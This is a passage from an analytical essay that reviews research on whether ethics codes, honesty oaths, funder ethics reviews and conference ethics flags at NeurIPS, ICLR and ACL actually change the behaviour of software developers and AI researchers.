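ACM intends its code "to serve as a basis for ethical decision making", and McNamara and colleagues knew of no earlier test of whether it does. They ran a vignette study, in which people read short descriptions of situations and say what they would do. The participants were 63 students from a third-year software engineering course, who earned extra credit, and 105 professional developers in the United States with at least five years' experience. A survey company recruited the professionals for $4,000.

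Each participant read that they had just joined a fictional company as lead developer. A randomly selected 29 students and 49 professionals read that the company's culture was based on the ACM code. They saw a short version of the code and could open the full text through a link. The other 34 students and 56 professionals read only that the culture was based on strong ethical standards. Everyone then read the same 11 vignettes in random order and, for each, chose one of two actions or said they were unsure.

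The researchers first tried interviewing people about their own ethical decisions, but concluded that participants might not remember any or might not want to discuss them. So they turned to a website where programmers ask each other for advice, and sorted 82 posts about ethics into six topics, including user data, code quality and honesty to customers. They also followed the design of an earlier experiment on company codes by Cleek and Leonard, and adapted vignettes from it. They tried out 21 vignettes on nine graduate students and mostly kept those that divided opinion, because people don't need a code to make an obvious choice.

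The table gives the professionals' answers to three of the vignettes. One resembles the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software detected an official test and reduced the car's pollution during the test. Another is about whether to copy company data to a personal hard drive to work at home, and resembles a dispute between the self-driving car companies Waymo and Uber.

| Vignette | Group | Answer A | Unsure | Answer B |
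|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen (A: build the cheating software) | With the code | 21 | 1 | 27 |
| | Without | 21 | 3 | 32 |
| Waymo (A: take the data home) | With the code | 5 | 3 | 41 |
| | Without | 6 | 3 | 47 |
| Intellectual property | With the code | 35 | 5 | 9 |
| | Without | 28 | 8 | 20 |

In the Volkswagen vignette, 43% of the professionals who had seen the ACM code would build the cheating software, compared with 38% of those who had not. This is the opposite of what ACM would want, but a difference of this size could easily be due to chance.

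McNamara and colleagues compared the two groups with a Kruskal-Wallis test, which ranks all the answers together and checks whether one group's answers tend to rank higher. They ran the test once for each vignette and applied a correction that requires stronger evidence when there are many comparisons. They found no significant difference on any of the 11 vignettes, for students or for professionals.

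Some participants may have ignored the code. The researchers had recorded the students' activity on the page with the full text, so they repeated the analysis without the two who had neither opened the code nor spent 30 seconds on the project description, and still found no significant difference. They did not track the professionals, for privacy reasons, but they discarded the answers of anyone who finished suspiciously fast or wrote nonsense.

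### How large an effect the experiment could have missed

Suppose half of the professionals would choose a given answer without the code. With groups of 49 and 56, the standard error of the difference between the two percentages is √(0.5 × 0.5 × (1/49 + 1/56)), or about 9.8 percentage points. For an 80% chance of a significant result at the usual 5% level, the true difference must be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the significance level plus 0.84 for the 80% chance), or about 27 percentage points.

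Few interventions have effects large enough for a comparison of this size to detect reliably. If reading the ACM code had persuaded 12 more developers in every 100 to refuse to cheat, the effect would have been worthwhile, but a single comparison would have missed it about three times out of four. For the Volkswagen vignette, the 95% confidence interval runs from 13 percentage points fewer professionals willing to cheat to 24 points more, a range that includes important effects in either direction.

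The correction for multiple comparisons makes small effects even harder to detect. In the intellectual property vignette, 71% of professionals with the code chose answer A, compared with 50% of those without it. On its own, that difference would be significant (p-value of about 0.025). But if the code had no effect, 11 comparisons would still produce at least one result this extreme about a quarter of the time, and the students' answers to the same vignette hardly differed (45% and 47%). McNamara and colleagues were therefore right not to count it. However, the correction also means that a real effect on a single vignette would have to be about 36 percentage points to have an 80% chance of passing the strictest threshold.

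Giving each participant one score for all 11 vignettes would have made the study more sensitive to a small improvement across all of them, without adding participants. But it would have hidden an effect limited to one topic. The researchers would also have had to decide which answers were ethical, which is difficult because they had deliberately picked vignettes that divided opinion.

### What the vignettes leave out

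The control group's instructions limit the conclusion as much as the sample size does. The control group knew that the company valued strong ethical standards, so both groups had a reminder that ethics mattered. The experiment therefore tested whether the ACM code adds anything to an employer's general statement about ethics. The difference might have been larger if the control group had received no such reminder, but part of it would then be due to the reminder rather than the code's content.

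The answers were also hypothetical. McNamara and colleagues asked about intentions because participants in their pilot interviews had been so reluctant to discuss what they had actually done. People often describe themselves as more principled than they are, but 42 of the 105 professionals said they would build the cheating software, so they were not simply trying to look good. A questionnaire cannot reproduce the pressure of a manager waiting for an answer. A developer who would refuse on paper might comply at work, with or without a code, but a code might matter more there if the developer needs a reason to give the manager for refusing.

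The researchers acknowledge that real decisions rarely come with only two options. This matters especially for codes, because much of their practical advice offers alternatives to complying or refusing, such as warning an employer or seeking review. If the code had prompted a developer to consider asking a colleague to check the plan, the questionnaire could at best have recorded that developer as unsure.

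Finally, participants in the experiment read the code only once, minutes before the decision. Members of a professional body may see its code repeatedly, in courses or at work. But people should remember a code best minutes after reading it. A code is less likely to affect the decisions of a BCS member who joined eight years ago and has not looked at it since.

Murphy-Hill was careful to say, in a press release from the researchers' university, NC State (2018), that they "were unable to find any effect" on developers' decisions. *Ethics in the Software Development Process* (2020), which argues that codes of conduct fail to guide software engineers, is less careful and reports that the researchers tested the codes' influence "to no avail". The experiment is evidence against the claim that showing developers a code greatly changes their behaviour, but it can't distinguish a code with no effect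 from one that changes one decision in ten.

### Developers who remembered a scandal

After the vignettes, participants could mention any news stories they had recognised. Nobody mentioned the Waymo dispute, but 19 of the 63 students mentioned Volkswagen. None of those 19 would build the cheating software, whereas 12 of the other 44 would (p = 0.013). McNamara and colleagues suggest that comparing a decision with a notorious case might influence developers more than a code does.

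The evidence for this idea is weak. It Will Never Work in Theory (2022), a website that summarises software engineering research for practitioners, points out that the sample was small. A larger problem is that the researchers could not randomly assign which students knew about the Volkswagen scandal. Students who follow the news may differ from their classmates in other ways, and a student who had just refused to cheat may have been more inclined to mention it afterwards.

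The professionals' answers add to the doubt. Only one of the 105 mentioned Volkswagen, although most were over 40 and the scandal had been international news for years. Many of them had surely heard of it and either missed the resemblance or didn't bother to write it down. If so, the question partly measured effort. Because the researchers published all their materials, another team could easily settle the matter by repeating the study and showing the news story to a random half of the participants.

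Even if the effect is real, the students may have learned more about punishment than about ethics. By the time of the experiment, Volkswagen had paid about $30 billion. A student who remembers this may refuse to write such software because companies get caught, and might still agree to write something equally harmful that has never been in the news.

### Codes inside companies

Researchers have studied company codes for much longer than professional codes, with mixed results. McNamara and colleagues list six earlier studies, mostly of business students and managers, in which people made fewer unethical decisions when there was a code. They also list two studies, including Cleek and Leonard's, that found no significant effect.

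In the most relevant older study, *The effect of codes of ethics and personal denial of responsibility*, Harrington (1996) asked information systems employees for their judgements and intentions about computer abuse, such as writing viruses or sabotaging a competitor's security. General company codes had no effect on the employees as a whole, but they affected those who tended to deny responsibility for their actions. Codes written specifically for information systems affected judgements and intentions about sabotage. The tendency to deny responsibility mattered much more than any code.

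Harrington explains the first result by suggesting that a code may clarify who is responsible and so remove an excuse. This would be useful in a large AI project, where people can easily assume that safety is somebody else's job. Clause 3c of the BCS code, on supervised work, might do this for a team leader. But Harrington measured what employees thought and intended, and the study is 30 years old.

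Schell-Busey (2009) searched ten databases for studies from before 2004 and combined the results of 36 in a meta-analysis, *The Deterrent Effects of Ethics Codes for Corporate Crime*. People in companies with codes did slightly better on every individual measure, by an average of 0.19 standard deviations for ethical judgements, 0.28 for intentions and 0.20 for behaviour.

An effect of 0.2 standard deviations is small. If half the people without a code would choose the ethical answer to a question, an effect of this size would raise the share to about 58%. McNamara and colleagues' experiment had only about a 13% chance of detecting an 8-point difference among the professionals in a single comparison, even before the correction. Their null result is therefore compatible with Schell-Busey's small positive average, and anyone who cites it as proof that codes are useless needs to explain why an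 effect of this size would not count.

Even 0.2 may be an overestimate. Only 27% of the studies in Schell-Busey's meta-analysis assigned people to a code at random. The others compared people at companies with codes to people at companies without them, and a company that writes a code may also hire more carefully or train its staff better. In 86.5% of the studies, the evidence about ethical conduct came from people's own reports. Schell-Busey looked for unpublished research but found little beyond dissertations, so the meta-analysis may have missed studies that found little or no effect. It also excluded 12 studies because they dealt with professional codes, so it is only indirect evidence about the BCS, ACM and IEEE codes.

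A second meta-analysis reached a different result. *Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels* (Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño, 2010) drew on more than 30 years of research into unethical decisions at work, and treated the existence of a code separately from its enforcement. According to *Effective, but not all the time*, a later experiment on code design, the meta-analysis found that intentions and behaviour were less ethical where a code existed, but that unethical behaviour was less common where companies enforced their codes strongly.

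Codes are unlikely to make people worse. A company may write its first code because of a bribery scandal, or because it works in an industry where bribery is common, and its employees would then look worse than average whatever the code's effect. Similar reasoning weakens the result on enforcement. Managers who already run an honest company probably find it easier to punish the occasional offender, so honesty could cause enforcement rather than the reverse.

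The evidence on enforcement is also limited. *Good apples in good barrels* notes that the conclusion depends on a small number of studies, and reports that conscientious people respond more to enforcement than others do. If that holds generally, penalties least influence the people who most need deterring. Schell-Busey found no significant effect when studies recorded whether a company enforced its code. The only significant result came from two studies that asked employees how strongly they agreed that their company enforced its code, and those employees may have been reporting their general opinion of the company instead.

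Research on enforcement gives BCS limited reason to think its own code works. An employer can see what its employees do and dismiss them for breaking its code, but BCS can do neither. If enforcement is what makes company codes effective, professional codes lack most of that enforcement.

Kaptein (2009), in *From Symbolic to Substantive Documents*, proposes that whether a code works depends on five factors besides its existence, including its content, how often managers communicate about it and whether they support it. Koetz and Hudson, in *The Influence of Formal and Informal Ethical Systems on Employees' Unethical Decisions*, examine codes and punishment together with colleagues' behaviour, and note that earlier findings on codes and punishment conflict. Both treat a code as one influence among several, which seems right. If an engineer in the invented repair project reads ACM's principle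 on disclosing limitations and then watches the project lead leave the gas reports out of the paper, the engineer will learn more from the lead's example than from the code.

### Honesty oaths

Unlike reading a code, taking an oath involves making a promise. *Honesty oaths can help companies curb dishonest behavior* (2025), from the business school IESE, gives the MBA Oath and the Dutch Banker's Oath as examples from business. An IESE researcher contributed to the largest experiment on the subject.

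For that experiment, reported in *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* (2025), Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues recruited 21,506 people in Britain and the United States to play an online game in which they could gain real money by evading tax. Some took no oath, and the others took one of 21 oaths that 44 experts had proposed, evaluated and selected. Each group averaged about 980 people, nearly 20 times as many as either of McNamara and colleagues' groups of professionals.

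Ten of the 21 oaths significantly improved compliance, by between 4.5 and 8.5 percentage points, and the best almost halved tax evasion. If oaths had no effect, about one of the 21 results would be significant by chance. The other 11 oaths produced no significant improvement, and neither the experts nor laypeople predicted which would work best. A professional body that wrote an oath by committee would therefore have little idea whether it would work.

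This study is the best evidence that any form of ethical wording changes behaviour, because it was large, assigned participants at random and made honesty cost them money. Participants promised to be honest just before they had a chance to cheat. BCS members also make a commitment when they join, but it covers 21 clauses, and the decision that tests it may come years later. The game also had no employer who wanted the tax evaded. The closest equivalent in an AI project, which nobody seems to have tested, would be a statement that an engineer signs immediately before submitting test results, such as "I have reported every run, including the ones we abandoned."

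The history of this field justifies caution about such ideas. In 2012 Lisa Shu and four colleagues reported in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that people were more honest if they signed a declaration at the top of a form instead of at the bottom. In 2020 the same five researchers and two others reported that they could not reproduce the finding. The following year, another group found strong evidence that somebody had fabricated the data in one of the original experiments, which used mileage figures from a car insurer's customers, and the journal retracted the paper. The retraction does not affect Zickfeld and colleagues' results, but it is a good reason to want a second large experiment before any professional body redesigns its forms.

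### Experiments with AI developers

No replication of McNamara and colleagues' experiment appears to have been published, with AI developers or anyone else, which is surprising given how often critics cite it. Experiments of any kind are rare in research on responsible AI, the usual name in industry for work on fairness, safety, privacy and similar concerns. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies, published up to August 2025, of people who build AI in companies. Interviews were the main method in 106 of them, and only two included controlled experiments.

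Deng and colleagues found that practitioners had become more aware of responsible AI and that companies used more guidelines and toolkits than before, though practitioners still often lacked training and support. Interviews are a good way to learn this, but they don't reliably show whether a guideline changed a decision, because a developer may sincerely credit a guideline for a choice they would have made anyway.

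In *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) report an experiment that tests something close to the Volkswagen idea. They began by observing meetings at a technology organisation whose governance team had written templates and training on responsible AI. Many data scientists ignored this guidance, which they did not think concerned their work. One skipped the sections on fairness and validation in a template, one team filled in its templates afterwards to show clients that it had complied, and a developer said she would use the templates only if somebody made her.

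The researchers therefore built a system that uses a language model to write what they call "sticky stories", which describe severe and surprising harms that a developer's own product might cause. In one, an AI system schedules lift maintenance by how much people use each lift. It keeps postponing repairs to the accessible lift, because only one employee needs it, until the lift breaks down with him inside. The invented repair agent could easily make the same mistake if it prioritised repairs that affect the most tenants.

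Nahar and colleagues studied 29 practitioners, most of whom had no particular interest in responsible AI. Those who read sticky stories spent ten times as long identifying possible harms as those who read ordinary stories, and added five times as many new categories of harm. These differences are far larger than any in the research on codes, but it is easier to get people to list harms, which takes a few minutes, than to prevent them, which may delay a release. The study did not test whether anyone changed a product. It also compared only two kinds of story, so it doesn't show that stories work better than a code.

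Worked examples may make a code more useful. "Avoid harm" gives a data scientist little reason to stop, because it applies equally to every project. A case in which a similar system hurt someone gives the data scientist something specific to check. ACM already publishes worked examples with its code, but a developer of repair software may not see much of their own work in one like Rogue Services, which is about criminal web hosting. Examples written for particular kinds of system would probably be more useful. Even then, a developer can read an example and carry on as before, unlike a grant applicant whose funder insists on changes.

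A better experiment on codes would record what people do. Researchers could hire developers to summarise an AI agent's test results for a client, with a few dangerous failures included among many harmless ones. A random third would first read the ACM code, another third would first sign a specific promise to report failures, and the rest would do neither. The researchers would count how many summaries mentioned the dangerous failures. They would need about 610 developers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 50% to 58%. At the roughly $38 that McNamara and colleagues paid per professional, this would cost around $70,000. The actual cost would be somewhat higher because writing a summary takes longer than answering a questionnaire.

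## Whether codes tied to funding and publication change research

A professional body can expel a member, but few employers ask about membership. Funders can refuse to pay for a project and conferences can refuse to publish its results, which matters to AI researchers because their careers depend on grants and on papers at a handful of selective conferences. Funders' and conferences' rules also apply to everyone who applies for a grant or submits a paper, whether or not they have joined ACM or IEEE.

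Such rules could lead researchers to write more about ethics, change what they study or build, or do less harm. There is plenty of evidence that researchers write more about ethics, but less that they change their projects, and it comes mostly from their own accounts and from comparisons of successive versions of papers. Nobody seems to have measured whether the rules reduce harm.

### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

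In 2020, Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI began requiring an ethics review before it released grant money. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) describe the first year in *ESR*. Applicants write a page or more about the risks their project poses to society, to particular groups and to the rest of the world, and explain how they will reduce those risks. The institute first selects proposals for funding on scientific merit. At least two members of a panel from fields such as computer science, medicine and philosophy then comment on each selected proposal. The panel can recommend against funding as a last resort, but the institute makes the final decision.

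American universities already had institutional review boards, which protect people who take part in research. Under federal rules, these boards are not supposed to consider the long-range effects of applying the results. For example, a board would examine the consent forms for a trial of the care-home robot, but not whether care homes might later use the robot to cut night staff.

The Stanford panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year, six for large grants and 35 for smaller seed grants. It sent back all six large proposals and ten of the seed proposals, or 39% of the total. It eventually supported every project, although at least one panellist was interested in vetoing several.

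One large project planned to build AI tutors. The panel asked whether schools would use them to replace teachers, and whether a system rewarded for keeping pupils engaged would neglect those most likely to drop out. The researchers committed to designing the tutor for classrooms with a teacher present and to testing it with diverse groups of learners. If they kept these commitments, the review changed the project. Another team wanted to detect stress at work noninvasively, and acknowledged in its statement that oppressive employers might use the technology for surveillance. The panel asked which design features would address that risk. The team eventually promised to explain the privacy features of its design in every paper. This might influence other researchers, but it only commits the team to adding text to its papers.

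Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the lead researchers on the seed grants and received replies from 23 of the 35 projects. Of the respondents, 58% said the review had influenced the design of their project, as did 67% of those whose proposals the panel had sent back. All the respondents were willing to go through the review again.

Interviews with 16 of the researchers support a more cautious conclusion. Four named a concrete change they had made, and six had barely started but expected the review to shape their work. Five reported no change. The remaining researcher said that the panel's concerns were about data the team had already collected. The biggest change was in an engineering project on wellbeing in buildings, where the review prompted the team to put privacy at the centre of its research, though the researcher said only that "we might flip our whole research approach".

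These are researchers' own reports, and the study had no comparison group. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that they did not know the researchers' attitudes beforehand and that a few people had applied because of the review. The researchers also had some reason to be polite about a process they might face again. On 26 of the 35 seed proposals, panellists raised ethical issues that the applicants had left out. This finding depends less on the researchers' opinions, but it doesn't show that the applicants dealt with those issues.

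Some of the effect came before the panel had read anything. One engineer described spending two hours with colleagues thinking of "bad ways of using this technology" because they did not want the panel to catch them overlooking something obvious. Members of a professional body face no comparable review.

By November 2024 the panel had reviewed over 160 proposals, worth more than $67 million, according to Stanford HAI (2024). One proposal was for an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals are toxic. While filling in the form, the researchers realised that somebody could use the algorithm to design poisons, and promised to monitor its use. The panel wanted stronger measures. After consulting policymakers, companies and other scientists, the researchers decided that existing guidance was inadequate and returned to the panel for help. Stanford HAI reports that the risk of bias came up in 80%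 of projects and the risk of deliberate misuse in 61%, but it does not report how many projects changed.

### Larger funders

The European Union has applied ethics review on a much larger scale. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* (Buljan, Pina and Marušić, 2021) examined proposals from every field, all selected for funding by two EU programmes between 2016 and 2019. Of 8,482 proposals, 58% received only conditional clearance, and very few were rejected on ethical grounds. Ethics experts found more than twice as many issues as the applicants had declared, and more than three times as many in the physical sciences and engineering.

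The experts attached 31,720 requirements to these proposals, but Buljan and colleagues did not count how many changes to the research resulted. Researchers can often satisfy a requirement by supplying a document, such as a local committee's approval, without altering an experiment. In the schemes for doctoral and postdoctoral training, more than 99% of the requirements fell due after the grant agreement, when the funder had already given up its strongest threat, refusing the grant. For European Research Council grants the figure was 26%.

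In the United States, a law reproduced by govinfo, the government's publications website, gave the National Science Foundation (NSF) until August 2024 to make applicants include ethical and societal considerations in their proposals where these apply. Later that month, the NSF was still asking for advice on how to do this. As PolicyRisk's *§19052 Research Ethics* sets out, the law allows applicants to assert that their research has no readily foreseeable implications of this kind. This option will appeal to applicants who are short of time.

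Requiring researchers to fill in a form probably achieves little on its own. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) describes an experiment in which nanoscience researchers had to submit a risk register with a British grant application. Most focused on fairly minor risks such as laboratory safety. Stanford had a similar problem at first, when applicants named a risk and then argued that it was unlikely, so the panel required them to say what they would do about it.

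Supporters of ethics review disagree about who should read the answers. FASEB (2024), a federation of American biological societies, urged the NSF not to use its scientific reviewers because many of them may lack the necessary expertise. It preferred to have agency staff check proposals that were close to being funded. Stanford HAI suggested adding specialists to the existing panels. Either approach would be better than asking reviewers to judge social effects outside their expertise.

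### From impact statements to a code at NeurIPS

Conferences intervene much later than funders, when the research is largely complete. The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the largest in AI, received 9,467 submissions in 2020 and 21,575 in 2025, according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025).

In 2020 NeurIPS required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, good and bad. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021) describes the official guidance as limited and cites earlier research in which authors were confused about how reviewers would assess the statements and wanted examples. *AI Ethics Statements* (2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 papers. Studies of the statements found that authors differed in how much they discussed harms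 and limitations.

The requirement produced 1,898 ethics statements where there had been none, but authors wrote them about finished work. A frank paragraph on how governments might misuse a face generator does not show that its developers built it differently.

In 2021 NeurIPS stopped requiring the statement and introduced a checklist on reproducibility, transparency, research ethics and social impact. A checklist gives authors more specific prompts than a blank page, but they can also complete it faster and with less thought. In *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*, Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues (2024) tested a language model that checked papers against the checklist, and authors volunteered 234 papers. Such a tool might detect that a paper never mentions consent, but it cannot determine whether anyone asked the participants.

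NeurIPS drafted a code of ethics in 2022 and published it in 2023. That year, reviewers could for the first time flag papers for failing to comply with it, and they flagged 53 in the main track. Under the rules in NeurIPS (2026), only the ordinary reviewers and programme chairs decide which papers to accept. Specialist ethics reviewers advise them and suggest improvements to authors. Ethics review is "not a disciplinary or punitive process", but the programme committee may reject a paper that grossly violates the code.

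### How many papers the reviewers flagged

A reviewer who sees an ethical problem ticks a box, and the organisers then decide whether specialists should examine the paper. The table combines figures from *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues), *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022), the NeurIPS report on 2023, and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) account of its 2023 review.

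| Conference | Papers flagged | Known outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2021, main track | 265 of 9,122 (2.9%) | Eight accepted on conditions; one rejected on ethical grounds |
| NeurIPS 2022 | 474 of 10,858 (4.4%); an earlier count gives 500 | Four severe cases in the datasets track, where ethics chairs recommended rejection or conditions |
| NeurIPS 2023 | 502 of 13,321 (3.8%) | None given |
| ICLR 2023 | 190 | At least 20 examined in detail; five accepted on conditions |

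NeurIPS does not appear to have published comparable totals for 2024, 2025 or 2026.

Conditional acceptance is the most direct way for a conference to use its power, because authors are published only if they meet the conditions. All eight papers that NeurIPS accepted conditionally in 2021 eventually appeared. Bengio and colleagues do not report how many of the conditions concerned the research itself. Ethics reviewers sometimes asked for new experiments or a different dataset, but they often recommended only that the paper discuss the problem. The organisers rejected one paper because its authors could not have made the necessary changes before the final deadline, though an adviser at the start of the project might have prevented this.

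Flags are also unreliable. In 2021 NeurIPS gave 882 papers to two independent committees. One flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, but they had only three in common. When two ethics reviewers examined the same flagged paper, they disagreed in about a quarter of cases about whether it had any ethical issue, and in another third they agreed that it had none. Some reviewers had flagged papers only because the results were badly presented. Keyword searches also found unflagged papers on surveillance and withdrawn datasets.

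The rate of ethics flags in the NeurIPS main track fell in 2023, and a change in the reviewers' form explains this better than the conference's report, which interprets the falling rate of flags as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. In 2022, reviewers flagged 80 main-track papers without naming any area of concern, and in 2023 they had to name one. Without those 80, the 2022 rate drops from 3.5% to 2.7%, so flags with a stated reason became more common in 2023, at 3.2%. The rate for papers about datasets fell much further, from 25% to 11%. That might reflect better datasets, but it might equally reflect different reviewers or a different mix of submissions.

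### What authors changed after rejection

The best evidence on whether projects change comes from ICLR, which publishes rejected submissions and their reviews. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) collected 47,893 submissions and found 2,498 with ethics flags. The number flagged each year rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026. They then searched for later public versions of the flagged papers that ICLR had rejected or the authors had withdrawn, and compared 446 pairs of submitted and later versions by hand.

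In 217 of the 446 flagged papers, the authors had changed nothing related to the concern. In another 153, just over two-thirds of those with a visible response, they had mainly changed the wording, for instance by adding a discussion of harms. In the remaining 76 (17% of all flagged papers), they had altered the methods or procedures in question by removing identifying details, obtaining consent, adding safety tests or restricting access to their data.

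Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left them out of the next version. Once ICLR has rejected a paper, its reviewers have no more leverage, and reviewers at another conference may never learn of the problem. In one of Nishi and colleagues' three interviews, an author called peer review "really about an editorial process". Yet that author had recruited 5,000 people for another round of annotation, so a researcher may make an expensive change without seeing it as a change of direction.

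The 17% figure may understate or overstate the effect of flags. It omits authors who abandoned a project because of a flag and those whose papers ICLR accepted, where reviewers had the most influence. Some flags were also probably mistaken. At NeurIPS in 2021, both ethics reviewers found no basis for 35% of flags. If the same share applied here and none of those flags led to a change, about 26% of the justified flags would have led to one. But some authors would have improved their methods anyway, and without a comparison with similar unflagged papers, it is impossible to tell how many of the 76 changes the flags caused.

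Nishi and colleagues recommend that authors confidentially disclose earlier ethics flags when they submit a paper elsewhere. An independent ethics reviewer would check whether the concern still applied, and the ordinary reviewers would not see the flags. This seems sensible because many flags are wrong, and a mistaken one could otherwise affect a paper's review at later conferences.

### ACL and the ACM code

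The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main scientific society for research on language and computers, has a code of ethics that draws on ACM's, and its principles help determine what researchers can publish. ACL Rolling Review's *Guidelines for Ethics Reviewing* asks reviewers to describe any problem in terms of the code and suggest a remedy. It also says they should not rely on their own country's laws, since the authors may live elsewhere. A separate checklist on responsible research gives authors and reviewers more specific points to consider.

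ACL also has a policy on publishing misconduct, the *ACL Policy on Publication Ethics* (Cahill, Derczynski and Jaidka, 2024), which cites ACM and IEEE policies among its sources.

ACL Rolling Review's *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines* require reviewers and editors to justify each ethics flag. A similar rule would have helped NeurIPS in 2022, when more than 112 flags in its main track came with no explanation.

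According to ACL's *2024Q3 Reports* (2024), reviewers flagged 391 papers for the 2024 conference, and the ethics chairs thought 75 needed a full review. Some authors withdrew their papers before that review. The reviewers recommended rejecting four papers and found major issues in about 26 others. ACL authors receive their reviews before choosing a conference, and only seven of the 26 papers were then submitted to the ACL conference. It accepted three, partly because of the authors' replies, and rejected four, though the report does not say whether ethics was the reason. The other 19 may have gone to different conferences, been abandoned, or still been under revision.

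ACL's *Ethics Committee Chairs Metadata at CL/NLP Conferences* records ethics reviews from 2020 onwards. It has columns for papers flagged, reviewed, conditionally accepted and rejected, but none for whether the research changed. Adding one would take each ethics chair a few hours a year and provide much better evidence of whether reviews change research than counting flags does.

### Codes of research integrity

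Universities and funders also have codes against fabricating data, falsifying results and plagiarizing. Researchers have studied this misconduct for longer than they have studied the ethics of AI papers, so their findings might show what codes can do when an institution can enforce them.

*Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors* (Gopalakrishna, ter Riet and colleagues, 2022) reports results from the Dutch National Survey on Research Integrity, which 6,813 academics answered. It estimates that about 4% had fabricated data in the previous three years and about 4% had falsified data. Misconduct was less common among researchers who subscribed more strongly to scientific norms, and among those who thought reviewers were likely to detect it. The link with expected detection was stronger, and the link with norms was only just statistically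 significant.

The survey cannot show whether a code that teaches norms, backed by careful reviewers, prevents misconduct, because it measured people's attitudes and expectations, not their exposure to a code. All Dutch universities have adopted the same national code, as *How do PhD candidates perceive good research practices* notes, so there were no universities without one to compare them with.

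Misconduct could also change how researchers answer questions about norms. Someone who has invented data without being caught has learned that reviewers don't notice, and may play down the importance of norms to feel better about it. Or a third factor could explain both answers. A good supervisor might teach scientific values and also check a student's raw data every week. The checking could then prevent misconduct, even though the values appeared to be the reason. *Prevalence of responsible research practices among academics in The Netherlands*, a companion paper from the same survey, lists mentors' support and pressure to publish among the factors that researchers think matter.

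Experiments would be more informative, but few good ones exist. Marušić and colleagues reviewed interventions to prevent misconduct and promote integrity for Cochrane, a network known for systematic reviews of medical evidence. *What Research Institutions Can Do to Foster Research Integrity* uses their review to illustrate that the little evidence available is "often of poor quality, negative or both". The most encouraging results were for plagiarism, where practical training with software that detects copied text may help. This fits the Dutch finding on detection, but no software can reliably detect that a team ignored the people its system might harm.

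### Why nobody has measured harm

A conference can count flags within weeks, but a harmful use of a published method may come years later, in another country, through a product that combines methods from dozens of papers. Researchers would also need to know what would have happened to the same projects without a review. If the toxicity algorithm never helps anyone make a poison, the Stanford panel may have prevented it, or nobody may have tried.

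Testing whether review alters projects is much easier. A funder could randomly assign some proposals to an ethics panel before work starts and give the rest only the legally required checks. A year later, assessors who did not know which projects had gone to the panel would compare each project with its original plan. The funder would need about 200 projects in each group to detect an increase from 10% to 20% in the share that reduced a serious risk. Stanford's programme took several years to review 160, but the EU could find 400 suitable proposals in a single year.

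### Burden and box-ticking

After several rounds of replies to the panel, one Stanford researcher said the last round felt "a little bit like busy work" because the questions were never going to change the research design. Luccioni and colleagues, who chaired the NeurIPS ethics review in 2022, warned against burdening authors with rigid protocols and preferred guidance to penalties. *Why research ethics should add retrospective review* (Dawson, Lignou and colleagues, 2019) argues that for some researchers, getting approval for studies on human subjects has become a "tick box" exercise to complete before the real work begins.

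The interviews at Stanford only weakly support the complaint about time. None of the researchers asked wanted a shorter statement, although nearly all said a much heavier process would put them off. Several wanted more help, such as examples and a list of common problems, and the panel added such a list for its second year. Bernstein and colleagues thought a first check by staff could halve the number of proposals professors had to read.

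Box-ticking is harder to prevent, because a researcher who wants the money has an incentive to write whatever will satisfy the panel. Dawson and colleagues propose reviewing studies afterwards as well as beforehand. Stanford similarly planned to ask for updates in annual grant reports. A team that had promised to test its tutors with diverse groups would then have to report whether it had done so, which would make it harder to claim a change it hadn't made.

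Some Stanford engineers also objected that a powerful panel might block important research because of what others could do with it. Bernstein and colleagues reply that researchers can still seek funding elsewhere. That reply would be weak if the NSF and most other funders adopted the rule, since researchers would then have few alternatives. A national funder would need to publish its criteria and allow appeals.

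Earlier review would also create much more work for conferences. Nishi and colleagues suggest requiring authors to submit their plans for an ethics check before they submit a full paper. NeurIPS asks each ethics reviewer to read up to five papers. At that rate, checking a plan for each of the 21,575 papers submitted in 2025 would take at least 4,315 reviewers, but 396 people answered its call for ethics reviewers in 2023. NeurIPS would have to limit the check to certain kinds of work, such as projects that collect personal data or generate faces and voices. Its organisers already know how to find many of these projects, because they searched completed papers for the same topics in 2021.

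## Whether employees can criticise or refuse

Employees who want to change an employer's project lack the leverage of a funder, who can insist on changes because researchers need the money. The employer pays their salaries and usually owns the information that would prove them right. Professional codes still call for honest criticism from engineers, but whether engineers can offer it safely depends mostly on employment law, which varies greatly between countries.

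### What BCS's confidentiality clause permits

BCS members can raise criticism inside the organisation without breaching confidentiality. For example, telling a manager that the hypothetical repair agent files gas leaks as routine discloses nothing, because the information already belongs to the employer. Members may also discuss anything that is already public. They may take confidential information outside only if the employer permits it or the law requires it, for example through a court order to produce documents.

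British whistleblowing law protects some disclosures that this clause forbids, and it voids any term in an agreement between a worker and an employer that would prevent a protected disclosure. That rule doesn't apply to the BCS code, which is an agreement between a member and BCS. In theory, a member could win an employment tribunal case over a disclosure and then face a complaint to BCS about it. BCS would probably dismiss the complaint. English courts have long refused to enforce confidentiality that hides serious wrongdoing, and a disciplinary committee could take the same view.

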